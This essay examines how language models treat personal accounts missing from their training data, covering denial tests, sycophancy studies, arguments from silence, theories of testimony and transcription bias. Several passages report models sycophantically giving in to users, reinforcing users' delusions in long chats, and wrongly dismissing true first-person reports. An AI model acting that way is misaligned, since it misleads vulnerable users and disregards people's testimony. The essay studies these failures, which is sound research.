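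When a company keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can't count mentions in it, compare the model with its training data as Schwöbel and colleagues did, or tell a missing fact from one the model has stored but fails to recall. Open corpora can suggest which broad subjects a secret corpus neglects, because different corpora tend to neglect the same ones, but they can't show whether it contains a particular page.

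An event that took place after a model's release can't have been in its original training data. The stated knowledge cutoff is a less reliable guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual knowledge may extend a few months past the cutoff, even when the model denies knowing anything after that date. A test would also have to rule out web search and later updates to the model as sources.

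### What a test of denial needs

A test of denial needs three sets of first-person reports, matched for length, tone, type of event and how likely they sound:

- true and well documented, such as a woman's memory of being born in a county hospital that has its own web page;
- true and poorly documented, such as the old woman's memory of the basin;
- false but plausible, such as a similar memory of something that never happened.

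The documented set is needed to tell whether a model denied accounts from the basin because the basin has a thin record or because the model denies all such accounts. The false set keeps a model from getting a perfect score by accepting every account.

The false-denial rate is the share of true reports that the model denies. It should be calculated separately for the documented and undocumented sets. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false reports that the model accepts. Replies that withhold judgement, neither denying nor accepting the report, have to be counted too. The table gives invented figures for three assistants.

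| Assistant (invented figures) | Denies true, well documented | Denies true, poorly documented | Accepts true, poorly documented | Accepts false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 1% | 4% | 92% | 88% |
| Suspicious | 3% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Noncommittal | 1% | 2% | 10% | 6% |

Training that turned the agreeable assistant into the suspicious one would cut false acceptances from 88% to 25%, which would look like a success to anyone who tested only for gullibility. But it would also make false denials of people like the old woman ten times as common. The noncommittal assistant has low rates of both errors because it rarely takes a position. None of the three distinguishes true stories from false ones well, since the share each accepts differs by only 4 to 10 points between the last two columns.

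Real models show a similar trade-off when users dispute their answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. The user either insisted, without evidence, that a right answer was wrong or supplied a note with good evidence against a wrong one. Training one Llama model to resist the insistence made it give in 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct itself when it saw the evidence.

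The apparent source of the evidence also mattered. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers, on average, when the evidence came as a "reference note", but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same text as a personal opinion, beginning "I think". Some of that drop may be a reasonable response to a hedge, but people rarely describe their own experiences in the form of a reference note.

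The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting valid corrections can be reduced. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. A different training method raised this to between 65% and 80% and still reduced sycophancy. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in to pressure and correcting real errors rise and fall together when a model has to answer briefly, but not when it has space to reason. It recommends that tests of sycophancy allow full replies and report both rates. None of these experiments included unrecorded experiences.

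### The nearest existing test

The KaBLE benchmark of beliefs and facts has true and false statements but no unrecorded truths. An experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing these. It used 40 true claims about events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, and 240 false claims about the same events, written by another model. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while playing the role of one of 50 American adults.

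The model rated the true claims 0.77 points higher than the false ones on average. The difference was only 0.28 points for false claims that the model said it had no factual basis to judge, so it could barely distinguish true claims from false ones when it didn't know about the event.

Guo and colleagues also briefed the models on persuasion techniques common in misinformation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing alone lowered the average belief rating for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower the rating for false claims. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false, ratings rose for true claims and fell for false ones. A test with only false claims would have missed the harm done by the first briefing.

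The study was not designed to measure denial, and it falls short of the three-set test in several ways. It has no set of well-documented truths. Its true claims came from news outlets and official sources, so they were undocumented only relative to the model's training data. A model wrote all the false claims and none of the true ones, so writing style may have revealed that some were false. The claims were also news items rather than first-person accounts.

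### Establishing what happened

Paper records that never went online are the most convenient source for the undocumented set. A researcher could use the district nurse's notebook to confirm the basin, and a model is unlikely to have seen the notebook. But a test made entirely from such records would cover only what nurses, clerks and inspectors thought worth writing down.

Interviews can cover more experiences. A researcher could talk to two women from the village separately, without mentioning the basin, and include it only if both described it. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had been telling each other the story for sixty years. Researchers can also arrange the event themselves, as Arnold and colleagues did with their chips, so that they know exactly what happened, but an arranged event like the colour of a chip is not a matter of life and death.

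False reports need as much care, because an invented custom may turn out to be real somewhere. One solution is to ask the witness to supply them. The old woman could retell her story with one detail changed, such as cold water in the basin, and confirm that this midwife never did that. Both versions would then have the same voice and nearly the same length. People who know nothing about the village could rate how likely each version sounds, so that researchers could also match the true and false reports on plausibility.

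The test would have to be large. If a model denied 2% of documented truths and 4% of undocumented ones, researchers would need about 1,100 reports in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Repeating the same reports doesn't help much. In one part of Guan's study, each set of statements was tested with four prompts repeated over 301 trials, and the models gave almost the same ratings every time, so the effective sample was little more than four prompts.

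### Who should judge the replies

Somebody then has to decide whether each reply is a denial, and automatic scoring is unreliable even for simple answers. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%. They also found that none of the 16 benchmarks and datasets they examined specified whose needs its results were meant to represent.

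People from the community can best judge whether an assistant has swapped their experience for a more familiar one. Outsiders could easily miss the swap if a reply about the basin drifted into hot water and towels. But judges should not know whether a report came from the true set or the false one, because they may see "that would be unusual" as insulting when the story is true and as reasonable caution when it is false. Using both community members and outsiders as judges, and publishing how often they disagree, would be better than relying on either group alone.

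The scoring rules also need to distinguish declining to answer from claiming that no record exists. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) uses an invented world in which the preferred reply to some questions about made-up events is that the knowledge base has no record of them. This works because the researchers control the knowledge base. A test that rewarded the same reply about a real village would treat the model's data as a complete history of that village.

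### Measuring unequal credibility

The two rates show how often a model gets reports wrong, but not whether it treats some speakers worse than others. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose measuring epistemic injustice as the distance between an ideal and what people get. For testimonial injustice, this is the difference between how reliable a speaker is and how much credibility the system gives them. Economists' measures of inequality can then show whether the shortfall is spread evenly or concentrated on a few people. They have tested this approach only in a simulation of a recommender system, and they acknowledge that such a number doesn't capture everything wrong with disbelieving someone out of prejudice.

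This measure requires the reporters' true reliability, which the researchers set at 0.8 in the chip experiment. For GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort, the shortfall was 0.11 for Black reporters and 0.02 for white ones. But because the formula uses absolute differences, it would also give Claude Opus 5 a shortfall of 0.11 for Black reporters, even though that model trusted them slightly too much. The formula should keep the sign of the difference to distinguish too little trust from too much.

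Arnold and colleagues use a different formula, which isolates the credibility that speakers lose because a model sets their reports aside:

loss = share of reports set aside × (average reliability given to the rest − 0.5)

For Luna this comes to about 0.16 for Black reporters and 0.03 for white ones. The calculation can reveal differences that an average hides. Luna set aside 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% of those from a white one, yet gave both an average reliability of 0.77, because it rated the Black professor as more reliable when it did assess him.

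Such tests should also describe each group in more than one way. The models' explanations for setting a report aside mentioned identity in 65% of cases where the reporter was described as "Black" and, in Spanish, in 70% of cases where the term was *afrodescendiente*, but in none where it was *negro*, the ordinary Spanish translation of "Black".

### Risks to the people whose testimony is used

A good test of denial would involve giving real people's private stories to systems that may treat them as lies. The old woman might agree to let a researcher read her story and still be hurt to learn that an assistant had labelled it a folk tale. In a small village, her neighbours could still recognise her if her name were changed, and changing enough details to hide her could make a true report false.

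Publishing the test would create another problem, because web crawlers can collect anything posted online. Xu and colleagues searched web crawls for the contents of 24 widely used benchmarks and found substantial overlap for 12 of them, including up to 40% of the entries in a reading test called SQuAD. Some of SQuAD's overlap is expected, because its passages come from Wikipedia. But if crawlers collect a set of undocumented experiences, those experiences are no longer undocumented, and the test stops working. The witnesses also lose control of their stories, which tools like OLMoTrace could make easier to find.

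Keeping the reports private avoids much of this, but makes the results harder for others to check. Researchers could run open models on their own computers, so that no testimony goes to a company, and let outside auditors see the reports under supervision. Commercial assistants are harder to test safely, because testing them means sending the stories to a company. Researchers would need the witnesses' explicit consent and a clear agreement with the company about what it may keep.

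## How should a model respond to a report it cannot check?

An assistant that receives the old woman's message has her word and, very likely, no record of the basin. It should count the missing record against her only as much as it would have expected to find one, which for a village birth in the 1950s is hardly at all. It can take her report seriously without vouching for it to other people or giving medical advice based on it. It is hard to get a model to do this without also making it agree with whatever anyone tells it.

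### What a missing record is worth

To argue from silence is to conclude that an event did not happen because some source does not mention it. Such arguments can be badly wrong. Palaeontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because it was missing from the later fossil record, until someone caught one off South Africa in 1938.

Yet people who know this still argue from silence, often with good reason. The earliest known printing of "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", in 1895, credits the saying to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had not covered Britain during the ice age, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few. The philosopher Elliott Sober resolved the apparent contradiction in a 2009 paper. Missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis if the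 evidence would probably have turned up had the hypothesis been true. Otherwise it counts only a little, and ignoring it usually does no harm.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. In odds form:

odds that it happened = prior odds × strength of the report × P(silence if it happened) ÷ P(silence if it did not)

The strength of a report is how many times more likely someone is to make it if it is true than if it is false. "Silence" means that the model finds no record of the reported event. Events that never happened seldom leave records, so the probability of silence if the event never happened is close to 1.

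Suppose one person tells an assistant about the basin, another says that the county shut all its maternity wards one winter, and the assistant finds no record of either. Suppose also that both stories have prior odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and that each report is ten times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If the assistant can find records of 95% of such closures, the odds that the wards closed are ¼ × 10 × 0.05 = 0.125, a probability of about 11%. If it can find records of only 5% of practices like the basin, the odds for that story are ¼ × 10 × 0.95 = 2.375, or about 70%. The basin story's probability would be 71% if the assistant ignored the lack of records.

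If events of that kind leave a record 90% of the time, the absence of a record exactly offsets the report, and belief returns to the original 20%. If they leave a record less than 60% of the time, the report is still more likely true than not.

How strongly silence counts as evidence against an event therefore depends on how likely a record was. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew estimates this by asking whether the source's author would have noticed the event, whether the author would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived and reached historians. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance of finding a record. If each is 90%, someone who began at even odds and finds no record should be 79% confident that the event did not happen. If each is 67%, they should be only 59% confident.

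Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospel of John, because the later church historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to it. The argument depends on six steps all succeeding, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each step has a 95% chance, the silence is still fairly persuasive, but at 60% it raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospel from 50% to only about 51%.

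A language model is further from the event than Eusebius was. Before it can recall the basin, someone has to notice the practice, write it down, keep the paper and put it online. A crawler then has to collect the page, a filter has to keep it, and the model has to retrieve what it learned. Even with a generous 90% chance at each of these seven steps, the model would recall the basin only 48% of the time, and its failure to do so would lower belief in the basin from 71% to 57%.

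Public events are different because many people could have recorded them. If a hundred people affected by the ward closure each had an independent 5% chance of leaving a trace the model could find, the chance of at least one such trace would be 99.4%. But if they all relied on one local newspaper that survives only on microfilm, their chances are not independent, and the model could find nothing.

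The formula also assumes that, once the facts are fixed, the report and the lack of a record are independent. This is reasonable for an eyewitness, who doesn't need a document to know what she did, but less so for someone repeating what they read, because without a record they would have had nothing to read.

None of these probabilities is easy to measure. Milstead quotes John Lange, who wrote in 1966 that historians "must continue to rely on their hunches". But rough hunches are enough for the basin, because any recording rate between 0 and 30% leaves belief between 64% and 71%. The historian Phil Magness notes that arguments from silence are common where records are sparse, as records often are for people marginalised by race, class or gender. By McGrew's method, silence should usually count least in those cases.

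### Trust by default and trust that must be earned

The example assumed that a person was ten times more likely to make the report if it was true than if it was false. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how much to trust a stranger's word before anyone has checked it.

David Hume held that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. His reductionist successors require positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on other people's say-so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, their main worry is gullibility. Without this requirement, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger who gave no particular cause for doubt.

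Thomas Reid disagreed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). He thought people have an innate disposition "to confide in the veracity of others". He argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but children are the most trusting. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady later defended a similar view. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

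Coady's side has a strong argument that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. A hearer may need Bill's word to confirm what Alice says, and Carly's word to confirm what Bill says. Nobody has personally verified more than a small part of what they believe about history or medicine. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him.

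The critics answer with stranger cases, such as one in which someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the notebook but also no reason to believe it, and accepting it seems irrational.

Both views cause problems when the hearer is a language model. A model often knows nothing about a user beyond the conversation, so a strict demand for evidence that the user is reliable would stop it from believing a user who reports a headache. Hume also advised discounting reports of events that the hearer has seldom observed. A model's nearest equivalent to observation is its training data, so a model that followed this advice would treat the basin as extraordinary, even though every woman in the village knew about it.

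Reid's alternative assumes that people also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Preference training can make a model agreeable without giving it that sense.

The old woman can be answered without settling this dispute. People are usually right about routine tasks they have done themselves, she describes the basin in detail, and she gains nothing by inventing it. A reductionist can count these as positive reasons, and a follower of Reid will find no cause for doubt. The two sides would differ more over a single unexplained sentence from an anonymous account. The encyclopedia describes hybrid views for such cases, on which the hearer needs only modest reasons for trust but the speaker must be reliable. A model can look for those reasons, but it can't guarantee that the speaker is reliable.

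### Delusions, false memories and propaganda

People who are losing touch with reality also report things nobody can check. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes concern that long conversations with chatbots can create or strengthen delusional beliefs, in severe cases leading to psychiatric hospitalization. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), a PsyPost news article, covers a *JAMA Psychiatry* study in which popular chatbots tended to respond badly to messages with signs of psychosis. Training models to trust users more would also affect users who are ill.

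This is the most serious objection to default trust, and the odds formula addresses only part of it. If a man says that his neighbours send him thoughts through the radiator, the prior odds that this is true might be one in a million. If he is ten times more likely to say it when it is true than when it is false, his report raises the odds to one in 100,000, so the model has no reason to believe him.

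Many delusions, however, are about things that do happen. A woman says that her landlord enters her flat at night and moves her belongings. Some landlords do let themselves in, and a tenant would rarely have a record of it. With the same figures as for the basin, a model would give her story about a 70% chance of being true, but neither the formula nor the missing record can show whether her landlord is coming in or she is having a delusion.

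In a long conversation, a model can also become overconfident by counting the same report more than once. If the woman tells her story three times and the model treats each telling as new evidence that is ten times likelier if the story is true, the odds rise to 250 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, even though she has given only one report. This is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that models drift for this reason. Reinforcement is also not inevitable. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* found that safer models resisted it and argues that other developers should now have to match them.

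Honest witnesses can also be wrong. The townspeople of Terni sincerely remembered a young worker's death as happening in 1953, when he had died in 1949. Psychologists have long known that leading questions can alter what a witness remembers, and an assistant could do the same by warmly embellishing a true account. If an old woman describes a basin in a cold room and the assistant remarks that it must have steamed, she may later remember the steam. An open question, such as "What was the room like?", is less risky.

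Propagandists can pose as witnesses too. Someone may write that he lived through a famine and nobody starved. Default trust doesn't require a model to believe him, because documents and other survivors contradict him, and Reid's followers accept that as a reason for doubt. An invented massacre with no record is harder to judge. Liars have good reason to choose claims that nobody can check, so a report is probably worth less than ten to one when the claim is uncheckable and politically useful. A model that sees one conversation at a time also can't notice when hundreds of accounts send the same story on the same morning.

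### Acknowledging, believing and acting

These dangers come mainly from models that endorse a report or help someone act on it. A model can acknowledge what a person said without doing either.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out a framework that requires systems to recognise users as legitimate knowers and to avoid marginalising their experience. Systems must also communicate their own limits in a way that people can use, which a generic disclaimer does not do. The framework is concerned with whether AI systems' outputs work as though the systems had beliefs, and leaves aside whether they do. It is a set of principles rather than a tested method, but it helps to distinguish the different things "trusting the user" can mean.

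Acknowledging a report means responding to what the person said, treating it as their account, without replacing it with a more familiar story. An assistant can nearly always do this. For example, it can respond to the tenant's fear and to the objects she found out of place without agreeing that her landlord moved them.

For a model, believing a report can mean treating it as true in the rest of the answer. The more likely the report is to be true, the more the model should rely on it.

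Whether to act on a report depends on the harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the report is to be true. Let c be the harm from acting on a false report, and b the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting is better when the probability that the report is true exceeds c ÷ (b + c). Suppose a man says that penicillin nearly killed him as a child, though his medical records don't mention it. If ignoring a real allergy would do fifty times as much harm as avoiding the drug needlessly, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A doctor should then choose another drug for now, even if the story is probably false.

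| Report | What to believe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The midwife put the afterbirth in a warm basin | She probably did; whether it revived babies is a separate medical question | Help write the story down as the old woman's account, but do not recommend the method |
| Penicillin nearly killed him as a child | Uncertain | Advise him to avoid it and ask a doctor about testing |
| The landlord enters the flat at night | Uncertain | Suggest that someone she trusts look at the flat with her, but do not help her write an accusation |

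To keep these apart, a system has to record where each claim came from. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) added software that labels each of a language model's claims as learned in training, retrieved, inferred or supplied by the user. The system never presents what the user said in the current session as its own knowledge. When a user corrects one of its existing claims, it accepts the correction only if its confidence in that claim is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the user.

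With a very small model, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to its stored beliefs and 15% of false ones. The rates rose to 87.5% and 42% when Cochinescu included corrections on subjects where the system had no stored belief, because it accepts all of those automatically. The system would have no stored belief about the basin, so it would store anything the old woman said about it, true or false. The test covered only 60 facts, and the labelling of sources missed the target set in advance.

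Cochinescu's templates present what the user said as "I believe", followed by the claim, without naming the user as the source. "You told me that the midwife used warm water" would be more accurate, and would still be true if the old woman had misremembered.

### Searching before contradicting

A model should search before telling someone that an event didn't happen. ChatGPT failed to do this when a journalist asked about the capture of Maduro. Searching is most useful for public events, because there is usually something to find about them.

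An assistant should interpret a search that finds nothing as carefully as it interprets having no memory of an event. If the web covers the county's newspapers well and a search finds no ward closure, that is stronger evidence against the closure than the assistant's lack of memory alone. For the basin, searching might raise the chance of finding a record from 5% to 7%. Finding nothing would then lower belief in the report from 70.4% to 69.9%. The assistant can say where it looked so that the old woman's granddaughter can try the county archive instead.

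Searching also fails if the model doesn't find or use the right passage. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* tested several methods that look up facts about invented future events in a store of knowledge. With a Llama model of eight billion parameters, these methods answered only 17% of questions correctly and abstained on 73%, although the store contained the relevant facts. Methods that put the facts in the prompt answered 63% correctly. A model may therefore say "I don't know" because of a poor search, even when the answer is available. The test used a small model and an artificial store of facts, so its results can't be used to predict how often a commercial assistant would miss a page.

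### Training a model to abstain

The same researchers also trained models to abstain. They had GPT-4.1 write questions about the invented events, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. When the model was supposed to learn the fact, the preferred answer was correct, and the rejected answers included needless abstentions. When the question was about an unknown event or a detail too specific to know, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane, the preferred answer was an abstention and the rejected one was made up. The preferred answer was an abstention in 40% of these pairs.

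They then tested three small models on 258 questions that nobody could answer from the material.

| Model | Abstained before training | After training on the synthetic data alone | After adding general preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Llama and Olmo abstained less often after training on the synthetic data alone, even though much of that data was meant to teach abstention. Perhaps learning so many new facts about 2030 to 2035 made the models more likely to answer related questions. Adding general training examples restored abstention in Llama, but not in Olmo. Developers therefore can't assume that adding examples of "I don't know" will make a model abstain more often.

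Even successful abstention training would solve only part of the old woman's problem, because it deals with questions and she has made a statement. "I don't know" is a good answer if she asks whether other villages used basins, but it may sound like a refusal to take her word for it if she has just described carrying the water. Training data would need examples in which the model admits that it knows nothing of the practice and then continues the conversation, working from her account.

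### Instructions against sycophancy

Developers can also instruct a model not to agree with users merely to please them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on three Chinese models with 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real searches. Each model received every question from a user who believed the right answer and from one who believed the wrong answer. The added instruction was not to go along with the user's view unless it was factually true, and it included an explanation of when to answer "uncertain".

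The table shows results before and after the instruction, with the models' reasoning switched off or on.

| Model and reasoning | Correct when the user is wrong | Correct when the user is right | Contradicts a user who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, off | 51.7% → 54.4% | 57.0% → 55.9% | 21.2% → 23.8% |
| Qwen, on | 56.1% → 63.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% | 25.7% → 31.3% |
| DeepSeek, off | 47.4% → 47.3% | 48.1% → 44.8% | 22.6% → 16.3% |
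| DeepSeek, on | 54.8% → 51.6% | 63.9% → 57.2% | 18.5% → 17.4% |
| Doubao, off | 42.1% → 37.8% | 52.7% → 42.5% | 15.5% → 10.2% |
| Doubao, on | 63.0% → 58.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% | 21.8% → 20.1% |

When the user was right, accuracy fell in all six settings. DeepSeek and Doubao lost correct answers because they answered "uncertain" more often, but they also contradicted these users less often than before, by a little in some cases and a lot in others. Qwen contradicted them more often, and with reasoning on, it contradicted nearly a third of them.

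When the user was wrong, the instruction reduced wrong answers in five of the six settings, but only Qwen gave more correct answers. The other two models mostly expressed uncertainty instead of agreeing with the user. This may be partly because the instruction, unlike the original prompt, specified when to be uncertain.

Some of the lost accuracy mattered little, because users in this experiment were right exactly half the time. Their opinions therefore contained no information, and an ideal model would have ignored them. In four of the six settings, the model was still more accurate when the user was right than when the user gave no opinion.

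Outside the experiment, people describing their own lives are right much more than half the time. If users were right nine times in ten, the instruction would lower Qwen's overall accuracy with reasoning on from 69.5% to 64.3%, whereas accuracy would barely change if they were right half the time. An instruction that looks harmless on a balanced test could therefore make a model noticeably worse at handling first-person reports. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues used general facts and single-word answers.

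The opposite instruction, not to fact-check at all, helped models acknowledge what users said they remembered, but it would leave dangerous errors uncorrected. A narrower instruction could be to check only the old woman's medical claim and accept her account of what she saw unless the model has a specific reason to doubt it.

### What developers ask of their models

Published guidelines deal more directly with delusions than with experiences missing from training data. In 2025, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania to its *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe describing this guidance as "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* likewise says that models should "avoid affirming ungrounded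 beliefs" that could be linked to mental distress.

This is sensible advice for a man who hears his neighbours through the radiator. Whether it suits the old woman depends on what "ungrounded" means. If the word covers anything a model can't find support for, her memory of the basin is ungrounded. Acknowledging her feelings wouldn't be enough, because she reported an event. A reply that said how precious the memory must be, but didn't address whether there was a basin, could follow Wolfe's wording and still disregard her testimony.

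Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks more generally that Claude acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. In the case of the basin, a model following this guidance would neither flatly deny the report nor assure the person that the practice was common.

OpenAI revised its guidelines again on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". The two kinds of premise need different replies. If a user asks why the Second World War ended in 1950, the assistant should correct the date. When the old woman asks why the midwife used warm water rather than cold, the assistant has only her word that this happened, and it can simply try to answer.

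## Can missing experiences be added to the data, and should they be?

Archivists, communities and developers can recover some missing experiences by scanning notebooks, recording witnesses or loosening data filters. But adding a few documents to the pretraining data changes little of what a large model learns. Giving the model those documents when somebody asks a question usually has more effect, and it lets the people who hold them withdraw them later. Some communities have good reasons for not wanting their records collected at all.

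### Scanning and reading handwriting

The district nurse's notebook would be cheap to scan. The broadcaster KPBS (2025) reports that staff at the Boston Public Library, scanning a large and fragile collection by hand, can scan 300 to 400 pages an hour. At that rate, somebody could scan the notebook in minutes, and all 53,370 pages of the Dutch East India Company wills in 133 to 178 hours. Finding the material, repairing it, cataloguing it and settling who owns the rights add to the cost.

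A scan is only a picture of a page until a person or a program turns it into text. Luthra and colleagues report that the Dutch National Archives transcribed the wills with handwriting-recognition software that got 5.3% of characters wrong in one test and 7.3% in another. If those errors fell at random, between 24% and 32% of five-letter words would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so the real share is probably lower. But a reader who can correct a misspelt common word can't guess the right spelling of a name like Bermoela.

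### Transcribing oral histories

The old woman's account isn't written down, so somebody would have to record her and transcribe the recording. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (Wong, Wong She and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of linguists in which an hour of recording took up to 40 hours to transcribe word by word. The paper's own project, run by members of New Zealand's Chinese communities, had 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews with five elders who spoke English, Cantonese and related varieties such as Taishanese. At that rate, transcribing the interviews would take about 508 hours. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, produced a first draft in five hours, though people still had to correct it.

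Wong and colleagues transcribed nine and a half minutes of one man's interview by hand to check the drafts. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The best version of Whisper had a rate of 12.1%, about what would be expected from published tests on English and Cantonese.

That average doesn't show where the mistakes fell. At one point the man said a phrase meaning "go to hell" in both Cantonese and Taishanese, and two versions of Whisper set to English transcribed this as "New Zealand or New Zealand". In another passage, a version of Whisper turned "bowl" into "bull" and a Taishanese "thank you" into "or Dear". One short recording can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a transcript could be nearly 90% right and still lose the words an oral historian most wanted to keep.

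People also speak less clearly in an interview than when they read aloud. The best systems get about 2% of words wrong on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). Error rates vary even more from person to person. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested one system on about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen people and found error rates from 3% to 32%.

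Some of this variation is between groups of speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. The most accurate system got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. As far as two different tests can be compared, Black speakers now get much better transcripts than in 2020, but even the most accurate system makes about three times as many errors for them as for white speakers.

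Larger and newer systems don't reliably close such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between standard English and the worst-scoring accent narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. Because they chose the worst accent each time, their figures apply to the people these systems serve worst, many of them second-language speakers, and not to everyone with an accent.

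Pauses can make automatic transcription less accurate, and interviews with old people often contain many of them. When Ginjala and colleagues added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest version of Whisper they tested made about four times as many errors on African accents but hardly any more on Canadian ones. Several newer systems coped well with silence. A large version of Whisper also made up text when transcribing Indian-accented speech, turning advice to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Readers are less likely to notice a fluent error like this than a garbled word, so they have less reason to check the tape. Oral history projects therefore need to pay people who know the dialect to correct the drafts, which is likely to be a large part of their cost.

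### Language projects run by communities

Some communities have built their own tools. Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Its speech recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Techs Values* (2026), a repost of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. Te Hiku also runs Papa Reo, a seven-year project funded by the government. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the project's aim as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build speech and language tools and keep control of their data.

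Commercial models already write Māori. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Pam, 2026) quotes a statement in the same magazine article that ChatGPT answers fluently in the standardised form taught in schools and heard on national television. That fluency does not necessarily extend to local dialects, and the written sources available to developers may not help much. For a University of Waikato report on building a Māori language model, researchers gathered sources that included the Bible, old newspaper articles and parliamentary debates. Te Hiku's arrangement with the public broadcaster RNZ over archive recordings includes a review of how well the transcription tools handle dialect and names that people no longer use.

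Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, operates on a larger scale. In September 2025 it received a 40-month grant of $4,998,785, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). Its African Languages Hub is seeking speech data for 18 languages and image, text and speech data for 40, TechAfrica News (2026) reports. The Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, with grants of up to $250,000, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026). Microsoft, one of the funders, lists maternal health, farming advice and local journalism among the projects' subjects.

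These figures measure effort. The Hub announced the grants in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will help any model answer people better. The need is also much larger than the funding. Gwadabe and Taban's *From Data to Impact* counts about 50 major African languages and more than 2,000 others with few digital resources.

More text in a language doesn't necessarily mean more first-hand accounts from the people who speak it. Volunteers can help train a program to recognise their language by reading prepared sentences aloud, without describing their own lives. Their community may benefit later, when it can use the program to transcribe recordings of its own elders.

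### Changing the filters

Changing the filters costs less than any new data collection, because the crawler has already fetched the pages. A developer could keep some of what a word list now removes, or mark offensive text and leave it in. But more abuse and pornography would also get through, which could make the model's answers less safe.

Developers could also publish how often each filter removes text about different groups. This would take little work and would let outsiders see which filters need attention, though it wouldn't restore the removed text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filtering with a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of text about Western women and 2.3% of text about Western men. To detect a gap of that size, a developer would need a random sample of about 1,400 unfiltered documents for each group. Counting first-person accounts separately would also help. None of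 these measures would recover speech or customs that nobody wrote down.

### Finding the people an index left out

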